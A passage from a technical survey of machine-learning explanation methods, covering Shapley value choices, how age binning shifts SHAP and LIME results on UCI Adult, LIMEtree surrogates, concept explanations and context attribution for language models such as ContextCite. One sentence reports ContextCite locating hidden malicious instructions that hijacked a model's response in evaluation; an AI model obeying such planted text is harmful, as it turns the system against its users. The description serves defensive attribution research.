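| Features that are on | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Home only | 1 | 1 |
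| District only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of home** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of district** | **0** | **0.25** |

The interventional values assign zero to the unused feature. The observational values split the credit, because anyone who knows the district can predict the output. These approaches are called "true to the model" and "true to the data", after Chen and colleagues' *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). The paper uses two applications on real data to argue that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

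The experiments above support using realistic inputs. A network's output on a tiled photograph depends on accidents of training and on the colour used, and it is little help to a doctor or a borrower who wants to know how the system treats cases like theirs. But realistic inputs can't separate models that differ only on unrealistic ones. A second lending model that used the district and ignored home ownership would give the same output for every real applicant, and so the same observational values. If the district stands in for ethnicity, an auditor needs to know which of the two models the lender runs, and has to test unrealistic combinations of district and home ownership to find out. Those combinations also become realistic once home owners start moving into other districts.

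Interventional values describe what the model would output if someone changed one feature and left the rest alone, while observational values describe how much knowing that feature tells us about the output. SHAP's definition is observational, but the common software usually fills in missing features with values from other rows. Users therefore often get interventional values, which can differ from the observational ones when the features are dependent.

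*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that the replacement should follow real-world causes. Setting a feature to its value changes the features it affects but not the ones that cause it. If home ownership and district share a common cause, setting the district doesn't change home ownership, and the causal values equal the interventional ones, 0.5 and 0. If each influences the other, the causal values equal the observational ones. This gives a principled reason for choosing a replacement, but it requires knowing the causal structure, which people explaining a black-box model seldom do.

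The choice between interventional and observational values is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy" and computes both on US census data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests interventional values for sparse models and observational ones for models with highly correlated inputs. Pixels and words are highly correlated, so that rule would favour realistic replacements for images and text.

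The remedies for missingness bias amount to choosing the observational average in this dispute, though their inventors mostly present them as repairs. An inpainter approximates that average by filling the missing region with content that is likely given the visible regions. Training on masked texts with the original labels has a similar effect, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model outputs the probability of each label given the remaining words. A region whose content the surroundings already imply then gets little credit, even if the original network relies on it heavily. Testing for that reliance still requires running the original network on the unrealistic picture. The test should use several replacements, since a change in output that occurs with only one colour may well come from the colour.

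## Comparative experiments: representations built to match the model and to be readable

The occlusion and deletion experiments kept the parts of the input fixed and varied what replaced them. Explanations also depend on how the input is divided into parts. In tabular data, someone often makes that choice long before anyone asks for an explanation. For example, a bank may store ages in ten-year bands to protect privacy. Some researchers have therefore tried to choose parts deliberately, either to follow the model's behaviour or to match the ideas people use when they give reasons.

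### Binning one column in front of a frozen model

In *SHAP-based explanations are sensitive to feature representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed that routine data preparation, such as putting ages into bins, can substantially change SHAP's importance scores even if the classifier stays the same. They noted that someone could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look neutral. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) asked whether the same happens to LIME and how much of the change is random noise.

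Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on UCI Adult, an extract of the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then kept the forest fixed. Before each input reached the forest, a function replaced the person's age with the midpoint of an age bin. The function used 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bins, every age under 41.3 became 29.2. The other 11 columns did not change.

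For 120 people from the test data, Patel computed explanations with and without the binning, using LIME and KernelSHAP (SHAP's regression-based version). KernelSHAP filled in the parts that were off with values from 40 training rows. LIME's default quartile bins would have binned age even in the control condition, so Patel disabled them. The LIME coefficient for age in the main experiment is therefore a slope, not the weight of an on/off part.

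Both methods draw random samples, so Patel measured the resulting noise by explaining the unbinned data again with different random seeds. The age coefficient typically moved by about 0.0004 for KernelSHAP and 0.002 for LIME, though the two are in different units. For each method, the table divides the median change from binning by this noise. The last column counts people whose SHAP value for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the noise measurements while their predicted class stayed the same.

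| Age bins | KernelSHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise | Predicted class changed | SHAP value moved beyond noise, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

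The forest's performance barely changed. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random high earner above a random low earner, was 0.914 without binning and never fell below 0.909 with it. A company that checked only performance after binning would not notice that most of its SHAP explanations had changed.

These ratios make the changes look larger than they are. KernelSHAP's noise is tiny, so a change can be many times larger than the noise and still be small. The biggest median change, with three equal-width bins, was 0.0215, or about two percentage points of probability. With ten equal-width bins it was about a tenth of a percentage point. Patel acknowledges that statistical significance is easy to reach here. The ranking of the columns also hardly changed, and the typical person's top three stayed the same in every condition. Someone who only wants a shortlist of reasons can therefore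 probably ignore the binning, but it matters when stating how much age counted.

Binning can affect LIME's coefficient even when the ratio is below 1. Such a ratio means that binning changed the coefficient by less than rerunning LIME with different random draws would have. The binned and unbinned runs used the same draws, so even a change this small can be an effect of binning. LIME's usual measure of quality, the share of variance that the surrogate explains, barely changed. It stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions, including the one where the age coefficient clearly moved.

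It is tempting to conclude that the model stayed the same and only the explanation changed. For KernelSHAP this is wrong. Write $q$ for the binning, $x$ for the explained row and $B$ for the background rows. Patel's identity is

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B)).$$

The left side explains the forest with binning applied to its input, at the original row. The right side explains the original forest at a row with a binned age, against background rows with binned ages. They agree because KernelSHAP builds each hybrid row by copying every column either from $x$ or from a background row. Suppose the explained person is 38, the background person is 60, and there are three equal-width bins. With age on, the hybrid row has age 38, which the binning turns into 29.2. Binning both people first and then combining them also gives 29.2. With age off, both orders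 give 53.5. The forest therefore receives the same rows either way, and in Patel's check on 12 people the two explanations were exactly equal.

So the 38-year-old gets the explanation that the original forest would give for someone aged 29.2. SHAP's explanation correctly reflects a change in what the forest received. The identity holds for any model and any binning that treats columns one at a time, so it applies well beyond this dataset, unlike the ratios in the table. It fails for LIME, which draws raw ages and fits its line to them while the forest receives binned ones. The LIME coefficients for the two versions differed by up to 0.016.

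Patel gives three possible reasons why SHAP reacts more than LIME but can't tell which of them apply. Shapley values must account for any change in the prediction, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME also fits one straight line across several bins, which smooths out the steps between them. Finally, LIME's noise may hide a real effect. If either of the last two reasons is right, LIME's apparent stability is a side effect of how it estimates its coefficients, and nobody should rely on it.

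The value used to represent each bin also affects how much the explanations change. When Patel used the median age in each of five equal-width bins instead of the midpoint, SHAP's typical change rose from 0.9% to 1.2% of the total attribution and LIME's fell from 0.26% to 0.05%. These results don't show which explanation is right, since, as Patel points out, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

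### Bins that follow the predictions

Equal-width and quartile bins do not depend on the model. Sokol and Flach propose using a decision tree to cut each column where the model's predictions change. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on one column at a time ("age below 30?") so that the rows in each final group, or leaf, have similar outputs.

To compare ways of dividing up a table, they score how mixed the outputs are within each box. For a model that outputs class labels, the score is the Gini impurity,

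$$L(H) = \sum_c p_c\,(1 - p_c),$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the rows in box $H$ that belong to class $c$. It is 0 when all rows have the same class and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. For numerical outputs, the score is the average squared distance from the box's mean. The score of a whole partition is the average over its boxes, weighted by the number of rows in each.

Suppose a model rejects the youngest 30 of 100 applicants and accepts the other 70. Without bins, the impurity is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Quartile bins put 5 rejected and 20 accepted applicants in the second bin, which has an impurity of 0.32. The other three bins are pure, so the average is 0.08. A tree reaches 0 with a single cut after the 30th-youngest applicant.

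LIME's on/off code does much worse than the quartile bins it starts from, because it merges all the bins that don't contain the explained row. For an applicant in the second bin, the "off" group contains 25 rejected and 50 accepted applicants, with an impurity of 0.44. The weighted average impurity of the "on" and "off" groups is 0.41, hardly better than the 0.42 with no bins.

Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four small datasets. Two have classes as outputs (types of wine, and breast tumours) and two have numbers (Boston house prices, and the progression of diabetes). They scored each method on the whole dataset and again on the neighbourhood of each row, meaning all rows within 30% of the largest distance between any two rows. The trees reached a comparable purity with far fewer groups:

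| Data | Occupied quartile boxes | Leaves a tree needs to do better |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, whole dataset | 441 | 80 |
| House prices, neighbourhoods | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes, whole dataset | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes, neighbourhoods | 245 | 112 |

These are the box counts before the boxes are merged into on/off codes. Merging can't lower the impurity, so a tree needs at most this many leaves to beat LIME's codes.

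The comparison is less impressive because the datasets are small. The Boston dataset has 506 rows, so 441 boxes contain little more than one house each on average, and a box with a single row has an impurity of 0 whatever the model does. The diabetes dataset has 442 patients in 428 boxes, and the tree that scores better has about two patients per leaf. Partitions this fine have nearly memorised the data, and a tree with 224 leaves is too large to read as an explanation. The scoring also favoured the trees, because they grow by reducing the same impurity on the same rows that Sokol and Flach used to evaluate them. Scoring both methods on new rows would have been a stricter test.

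Sokol and Flach also used the datasets' true labels in place of a model's predictions, and argue that this doesn't affect the experiment's validity. That is reasonable for the general claim that a method that uses the outputs matches them more closely than one that doesn't, but less convincing for the leaf counts. House prices contain noise that a model would smooth out, so a tree might well need fewer leaves to match a model's predictions than to match the prices. The experiment measured how well the trees match the data, but not whether they match a particular classifier equally well.

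Bins that match the model can also be harder to read. A tree may cut age at 37.5 because the predictions change there, whereas a reader would think in decades. Sokol and Flach want the bins to be meaningful to the reader as well as uniform, and suggest joining non-adjacent ranges when this helps, such as "very low or very high". They also argue that every explained row needs its own bins, since no single set fits the model well everywhere. This makes explanations harder to compare. If one applicant's explanation refers to ages 30 to 37 and another's to ages 25 to 50, the two coefficients for "age" measure different things.

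A leaf usually combines conditions on several columns, such as "more than 6.5 rooms and a low crime rate". Each row falls into exactly one leaf, so one can't switch leaves on and off independently, and there is little point in fitting a linear model on top of them. The tree itself then has to be the surrogate.

### One tree for several classes

When LIME explains a photograph of a dog with a ball, the user gets a separate list of coefficients for each of the classes "tennis ball", "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever", and has to combine them. *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) replaces the separate linear models with one decision tree whose leaves give the probabilities of several classes at once.

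LIMEtree creates its variants and runs the model on them as LIME does. It then grows a tree on the presence vectors, and every split asks whether one particular part is on. A leaf predicts the average probability of each class over the vectors that end up in it. The tree keeps growing until its error falls below a level that the user sets. For several classes $C$, the error is

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_z \pi(z)} \sum_z \pi(z)\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c \in C} \big( f_c(h_x(z)) - g_c(z) \big)^2 ,$$

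where $f_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$, $g_c$ is the tree's, and $\pi(z)$ is the proximity weight. The factor of one half keeps the error between 0 and 1, since the squared differences between two lists of probabilities add up to at most 2. That happens when each list puts all its probability on a different class.

Unlike a linear surrogate, a tree can match the model on all eight texts in the "not bad film" example. It splits on "not" and then on "bad", which gives four leaves with the outputs 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The tree also shows the two opposite effects of "bad", which cancelled out in the linear surrogate's coefficient of zero.

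*LIMETREE* presents consistency between classes as a second advantage, since separate surrogates can give conflicting evidence. Linear surrogates are already consistent in one respect. If LIME uses the same variants for every class and keeps all the parts, each part's coefficients add up to 0 over all the classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. Contradictions are more likely when LIME picks a different short list of parts for each class. A tree shows more directly which class has the highest probability. If a separate surrogate for "tennis ball" predicts 0.4, the reader can't tell whether one other class has the remaining 0.6 or several classes share it.

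### How the fidelity guarantee works

A shallow tree is still an approximation, so *LIMETREE* adds a correction step. For each leaf, it finds the presence vector that reaches it with the fewest parts off. This vector is unique because the path to the leaf fixes some parts and all others can stay on. It then runs the model on the input rebuilt from this vector and replaces the leaf's prediction with the model's output.

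Suppose a tree for "not bad film" splits only on "not". The full review has the fewest deletions among the texts that contain "not", and the model outputs 0.8 for it. Among the texts without "not", "bad film" has the fewest deletions, and the model outputs 0.1 for it.

| Texts | Model | Tree with averages | Tree after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad film", "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "not film", "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
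| "bad film", "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "film", empty text | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

After the correction, a reader can rely on the statement that deleting only "not" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1. The tree with averages would have given a drop of 0.3. But the corrected tree is worse on the other texts, and its mean squared error over all eight texts doubles from 0.04 to 0.08.

*LIMETREE* proves that, if the back-map is deterministic, the explanations drawn from the corrected tree's structure, such as "removing these two parts would change the class to B", are exactly correct. For the tree to be correct for every question of the form "what if part 3 were absent?", it has to grow until each presence vector has its own leaf. With $d$ parts, that requires $2^d$ leaves and $2^d$ runs of the model.

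An example in *LIMETREE* shows why the distinction matters. A network classifies a photograph with eight regions as "tennis ball" with 99.28% probability. In a tree limited to two levels, one leaf covers the images in which region 8 (the ball) is hidden and region 3 (the dog's face) is visible. That leaf gives the two breeds of retriever nearly equal probabilities, but when only the ball is hidden, the network gives "golden retriever" a probability of 97%. Both figures can be correct because the leaf appears to hold an average over all 64 of these images, while the 97% is for just one of them.

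The complete tree for this photograph also covers more unusual combinations of hidden regions. With the ball still visible, hiding regions 2, 3 and 7 makes "golden retriever" the top class, at 54%. Hiding both the ball and region 1, which shows part of the dog, makes the network output "tennis ball" again. A list of eight coefficients couldn't represent this result, but the tree doesn't show why it happens. Regions 2 and 7 border on the ball and may include some of its pixels, so the network could be recognising what is left of the ball, or it could be responding to the black patches.

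### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the reachable inputs. A complete tree is a table of the model's outputs on all $2^d$ of them, arranged as questions, so like any surrogate, it doesn't show how the model behaves on other inputs. It also reproduces any missingness bias exactly, which is a concern for the image experiments because they used black patches.

The complete tree is exact, but it is no longer a simplification. With eight parts it has 256 leaves, and with 20 it has more than a million. *LIMETREE* argues that the number of parts should be small because people can't reason about many. It adds that users needn't see the whole tree, since they can ask "what if" questions and get short answers. But anyone who can run the model can answer such a question directly by rebuilding one input. The paper does this itself when its two-level tree is too incomplete to answer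 a question about the ball. The tree is more useful for searches, such as finding the smallest set of regions whose removal changes the class.

Summaries of an exact tree can still mislead. *LIMETREE* includes feature importance among the explanations that full fidelity makes trustworthy, and measures it by how much the splits on each part reduce the impurity. For "not bad film", two trees can match the model on every text and still give different importances. If the tree splits on "not" first, that split removes 36% of the variance and the later splits on "bad" remove the other 64%. If it splits on "bad" first, that split removes nothing, because the average output is 0.45 with or without the word, so "not" gets 100% of the importance. The usual learning procedure would build the first tree, but only because it picks the split with the largest immediate gain. These scores also have no sign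 and aren't specific to a class, as *LIMETREE* acknowledges.

The guarantee doesn't cover tables because their back-map is random, so one presence vector can lead to several different outputs, and a leaf can't match them all. For tables, *LIMETREE* suggests growing the tree on the original columns, which removes the on/off vector.

### LIMEtree compared with LIME

*LIMETREE* tested both methods on images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a different pretrained network for each dataset. It also tested them on two tables, using a logistic regression for wine measurements and a small neural network for forest cover types. It explained the three most likely classes for each input. For images, it ran the networks on every possible presence vector, so the errors cover all reachable inputs. For tables, it sampled 10,000 rows around each explained row and used quartile bins. LIME kept all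 its parts, which gives it its best possible fit.

- The basic tree had a lower error than LIME on both images and tables at two thirds of the maximum depth.
- The tree with corrected leaves did better than LIME on images at three quarters of the maximum depth. On tables it didn't match the basic tree's performance even at full depth, because each corrected leaf copies the output for a single row.
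- The complete tree had no error on images, as the proof requires, but some error remained on tables.

*LIMETREE* describes the first result as better fidelity at two thirds of LIME's complexity, but that comparison depends on how complexity is measured. The paper measures a tree's complexity as its depth divided by the number of parts, and LIME's as the share of nonzero coefficients. With nine parts, a tree at two thirds of the maximum depth has six levels and up to 64 leaves. For three classes, that is up to 192 probabilities, while three LIME explanations have 30 numbers, including the intercepts. A surrogate with several times as many adjustable numbers ought to fit better. The experiment shows that parts interact enough in these models for a tree to capture something that a sum misses, but not that trees give more accuracy for the same reading effort.

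A pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning, points to the same difficulty. They answered questions such as how the presence of a cat in a picture affects the network's confidence that there is a dog. *LIMETREE* reports that they got 25% more questions right with the tree than with LIME. All of them rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and reading explanations off the tree difficult or very difficult. With so few participants, the difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance, but their agreement about difficulty is less likely to be.

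### Parts that are concepts

Superpixels, words and bins all have a fixed place in the input, but many things that people would give as reasons, such as the sarcasm of a review or the politeness of an email, do not. Deleting words can't make an email impolite without also changing something else.

Representations can be made somewhat more readable while still using fixed pixels and words. Sokol and Flach suggest merging separate superpixels that show the same thing, such as all the patches of background, or letting people mark the objects themselves. They also suggest covering a region with another object or filling it in to match its surroundings, but note that this is hard to automate and works mainly where each region is a self-contained object. Switching off a tone of voice requires the back-map to rewrite the text, because tone isn't a region.

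Whoever builds the explanation then has to decide what "absent" means. An email without politeness could be neutral or rude, and a review without its complaint about the service could praise the service or not mention it. Each choice gives a different composed function and different coefficients, just as different replacement colours do for superpixels. The instructions to the rewriter are therefore part of the explanation, and a reader who sees only "politeness: +0.2" doesn't know what the model's output on the polite email was compared with.

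A rewriter may also make changes it wasn't asked to make. In an invented example, a sentiment model gives a review a 0.20 probability of being positive. A language model rewrites the review without its complaint about the service, and the probability rises to 0.60, so the complaint seems to account for 0.40. But when the language model is asked to rewrite the review and keep everything, the result scores 0.35, perhaps because the rewriting fixed the spelling and softened the tone. That leaves only 0.25 for the complaint. This control requires one extra rewrite and serves the same purpose as Patel's repeated runs on unbinned data, which showed how much the numbers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

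If the method uses the original text when all concepts are on and a rewritten text otherwise, the effect of rewriting distorts the coefficients. In the example, rewriting adds 0.15 to the output on every variant except the original. With three concepts, this lowers each Shapley value by 0.05, because each concept is switched on last in a third of the possible orders and is then assigned the whole 0.15 drop. With LIME's image-style sampling and equal weights, each coefficient falls by 0.0375, according to the formula for a detector that needs three parts. Putting the original through the rewriter as well removes this error. The explanation then describes the rewritten review, for which the model outputs 0.35, and readers should be told that the prediction for the original was 0.20.

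Rewriting everything doesn't help if removing one concept tends to remove another. Suppose that in 30% of the cases where the rewriter removes a complaint about the service, it also removes one about the price. If the price complaint lowers the probability by 0.20, then removing the service complaint will appear to raise the probability by an extra $0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.06$ on average. Finding these unintended removals requires checking each rewritten text for all the concepts, including those that were supposed to stay. A separate classifier can do this, but its mistakes then become part of the measurement.

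Text generation is also random, so the same presence vector can produce different texts, just as it can produce different rows in tabular LIME. Storing one text for each vector would make the back-map deterministic and restore LIMEtree's guarantee, but only for the stored texts. A different set of rewrites could give the tree different leaves.

*LioNets* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2019) creates the variants inside the network. It makes small changes to the numbers in the last hidden layer, and a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct inputs from that layer, turns each changed list of numbers into a new input. The surrogate learns from the decoded inputs and the network's predictions. The variants are therefore close to the original in the network's own representation, which a photograph with half its patches painted over probably isn't. But LioNets needs access to the inside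 of the network, so unlike LIME it isn't model-agnostic. Nobody chooses which part of the input to switch off, either, so if the decoder usually changes two words together, the surrogate can't show which one mattered.

*ConLUX* (2024) keeps LIME's on/off vector but applies it to concepts, such as topics in a text or objects in a picture. It uses large pretrained models to find the concepts and adapts LIME, KernelSHAP and two rule-producing methods to work with them. In its evaluation, the concept versions were more faithful and easier to understand than the originals. Faithfulness is hard to compare across representations, because a surrogate over topics and a surrogate over words learn from different variants of the same text, and each can fit its own variants well. A fair comparison needs a common set of test inputs that neither method's back-map produced, such as real texts on similar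 subjects.

### Testing concept explanations with simple surrogates

Other methods look for concepts inside a vision network, usually as directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers that the layer computes for an image). They score each image on every concept and list how much each concept contributes to a class. These methods don't rewrite anything, but the concepts they find may not account for the network's output.

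*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tests such explanations with a linear surrogate that predicts the network's output from the concept scores, and measures the error over all the output classes, not just the predicted one. It argues that earlier tests made explanations look better than they were, either because their surrogates were too complex or because they relied on deleting concepts, which it found to be a poor measure of faithfulness.

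A complex surrogate can hide a bad explanation. For example, if a layer has 512 activations and an explanation uses 512 concepts with randomly chosen directions, those directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the activations can be reconstructed exactly from the concept scores. If a test then feeds the reconstruction through the rest of the network, the output matches the model's perfectly even though the concepts are meaningless, because the match relies on computation that the explanation doesn't show.

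Because of this worry, the paper checked whether the tests themselves score explanations built from random concepts worse than real ones, as they should. The earlier surrogates failed this check. With the linear surrogate, many methods whose concepts look convincing in pictures were not faithful. A reader of a concept explanation sees scores and weights and can do little more than add them up, so a linear surrogate tests roughly what the reader would conclude.

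The same check would be useful for on/off explanations of images. One could divide a photograph into as many random groups of pixels as it has objects and fit a surrogate to those groups. If this surrogate fits as well as the one over objects, the object surrogate's good fit is not evidence that the network treats the objects as units. The random groups would need to be similar to the objects in size and shape, because scattered missing pixels affect a network differently from one large missing patch.

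## Ablation studies of language models: on/off vectors over passages and sentences

A classifier outputs a number, so a surrogate can be fitted to it directly. A language model outputs text, so the method also needs a number that measures how much the answer depended on the parts of the input being switched on and off. When someone gives the model ten articles and a question, the natural parts to switch are the articles or their sentences.

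### Scoring a fixed response

The usual solution keeps the original response and works out how probable it is under a reduced prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Let $Q$ be the question and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ the tokens of the response. For a presence vector $z$, the back-map $h_x(z)$ keeps only the parts of the documents that are on, and the composed function is

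$$p(z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p\big(r_t \mid h_x(z),\, Q,\, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}\big).$$

Given the reduced documents, the question and the original response, the model computes the probability of each response token in one forward pass, without generating new text. The product of these probabilities is $p(z)$, the probability of the whole response. Many methods use $\log p(z)$, which turns the product into a sum.

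A score of this kind supports claims such as "without this sentence, this exact response would have been less probable", but it does not show what the model would have written instead. Suppose a user asks when a bridge closed, and the model answers "1987" with probability 0.9. If removing one sentence from the documents lowers that probability to 0.05, the model might now answer "1978", or reply that the documents give no date. If removing it lowers the probability only to 0.6, "1987" is still the most likely answer, although the sentence gets a clearly positive score.

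In a long response, a large change in one token's probability and small changes in many tokens' probabilities can lower the log-probability by the same amount. If the probability of one of 40 tokens, the year, falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the response's log-probability drops by 2.3. It also drops by 2.3 if all 40 tokens fall from 0.9 to 0.85 because the model would now word the same answer slightly differently. Scoring one statement at a time reduces this problem because each score covers fewer tokens.

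### ContextCite, step by step

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied LIME's recipe to generated text. The method has four steps.

1. Split the documents into parts, usually sentences, and choose a statement in the response to explain.
2. Draw $n$ random presence vectors, switching each sentence on with probability one half, and delete the sentences that are off.
3. Run the model on each reduced prompt and record the probability $p(z_i)$ of the statement, given the part of the response that comes before it. Convert it to $y_i = \log\frac{p(z_i)}{1-p(z_i)}$, the logit.
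4. Fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

The coefficient $w_j$ is the score of sentence $j$.

The surrogate predicts the logit because a sum of coefficients can go below 0 or above 1, while a probability can't. On the logit scale, a sentence that multiplies the odds of the statement by ten adds 2.3, whatever the odds were before. When the statement is long, its probability is small, so the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

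Unlike LIME, ContextCite has no proximity weights, so apart from the shrinkage caused by the penalty, a score measures the average effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing, as with image LIME. Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of the ones that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

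In one example, ContextCite explained a statement about the weather in Antarctica using 98 sentences of context and only 32 runs of the model. Ordinary least squares would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 coefficients and an intercept. The Lasso needs fewer runs here because most of the coefficients are close to zero. If only $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$. Two sentences mattered in this example, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

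### The two tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. The *top-k log-probability drop* removes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences from the full context and measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls. A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) adds up the scores of the sentences that are on in each of a new set of random presence vectors, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities.

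The drop tests the scores on the nearly complete context, whereas the LDS tests them on contexts with half of the sentences missing. The LDS uses only ranks, so it would not change if every score were ten times too large.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024, with up to 1,000 examples each from two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and sentence similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs. Its LDS was lower when the parts were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

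Switching off each sentence in turn finds the largest possible drop for $k = 1$, but needs one run per sentence. In one of the datasets, examples had 166 sentences on average and at most 872.

ContextCite also ranked a hidden malicious instruction first in more than 95% of cases where one had hijacked the response, though two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 cases. In one apparent failure, the model had refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire above the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

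### Repeated facts, earlier statements and prior knowledge

When several sentences contain the same fact, a linear surrogate can make each of them look unimportant, even if the fact is essential to the answer. Suppose a statement scores 1 if at least one of $r$ copies of the fact is on, and 0 otherwise. A copy matters only when all the others are off, so its coefficient is $1/2^{r-1}$, which is 0.5 for two copies and 0.06 for five. Removing any single copy from the full context doesn't change the score.

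Statements that follow from earlier ones cause a different problem. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the documents get little or no credit for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. One remedy is to trace the second statement to the first, and the first to the documents. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations in which a model calls tools over many turns. Tracing recovered such chains on all four models tested, with both ContextCite and attention-based scores. Using ContextCite takes considerable computation, as each call requires 64 runs over the conversation.

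The hardest case is a passage that contains something the model already knows. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that correctly describes a function in an old version of a software library. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the page barely changes the answer, so the page scores near zero.

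They tested ContextCite and three other methods on Llama-3-8B and two 2025 models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Some of their tests measured task accuracy instead of the probability of a fixed response. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite's top three passages alone recovered 63% of the accuracy gained from the full context, and leaving them out removed 50% of that gain. On Qwen3-8B, the top passage alone recovered 53%, but leaving it out removed only 21%, which suggests that other passages or the model's own knowledge could partly replace it. ContextCite's figures for Llama-3-8B are all multiples of one eighth, so the accuracy gain used as the denominator may be small and the differences between methods noisy.

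Trinh and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on some of the material and compared the ranking of the passages before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, ContextCite scored 0.42 on Llama-3-8B and 0.39 on Qwen3-8B. They consider this a failure because a passage that supports the answer still does so after the model has learned its content.

If a model is fine-tuned on a passage's content, whether the passage's ranking should change depends on what it means for a passage to contribute to a response. If it means that removing the passage would change the response, the ranking should change, because the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage. If it means that a reader can check the response against the passage, the ranking should stay the same, but no method based on removal measures this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish sources that cause a statement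 from sources that support it. A low score could mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. Running the model with no documents should help to separate the two, but Trinh and colleagues tried a version of this with ContextCite and found that it did not reliably identify where the knowledge came from.

Researchers still use both of ContextCite's original tests on newer models. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies them to four vision-language models that write long chains of reasoning, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with image regions as the parts. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores the reasoning steps and measures how fast the output changes as the top-ranked steps are removed. Its method, AttriCoT, did best in nearly all comparisons across four models and five datasets.

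None of these results guarantees accuracy on a new prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that surrogates lack formal guarantees and can fail when pieces of the context interact. They instead estimate the effect of deleting each token on its own. Their method fades tokens out gradually and assumes that the output is *stable*, meaning that the higher-order terms of its Taylor expansion in the fading weights shrink quickly. Under this assumption, only a few tokens can have effects that are hard to estimate, so the method deletes those one by one and estimates the rest from derivatives in random directions. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of model evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. The method needs access to the model's internals, and Liaw and colleagues tested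 it only on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

### When the model returns only text

Companies that sell access to a model often return its text without the probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, deal with this in a framework called MExGen. It lets the model write a new response to each reduced prompt and scores how similar the new response is to the original. They call the function that turns text into a number a *scalarizer*, and compared several:

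- the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts;
- BERTScore, which matches the words of the two texts using a language model's representations of them;
- BARTScore, the probability that a separate model would produce the original response when given the new one;
- the log-odds, from a model trained to judge logical inference, that the new response follows from the original.

This answers the objection that the model might never have produced the fixed response from the reduced prompt, because the score now depends on what the model writes. But the surrogate then explains the similarity score as much as the model. "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open" share nearly all their words, so a similarity score may rate them as close. Rewording that keeps the meaning also lowers the score.

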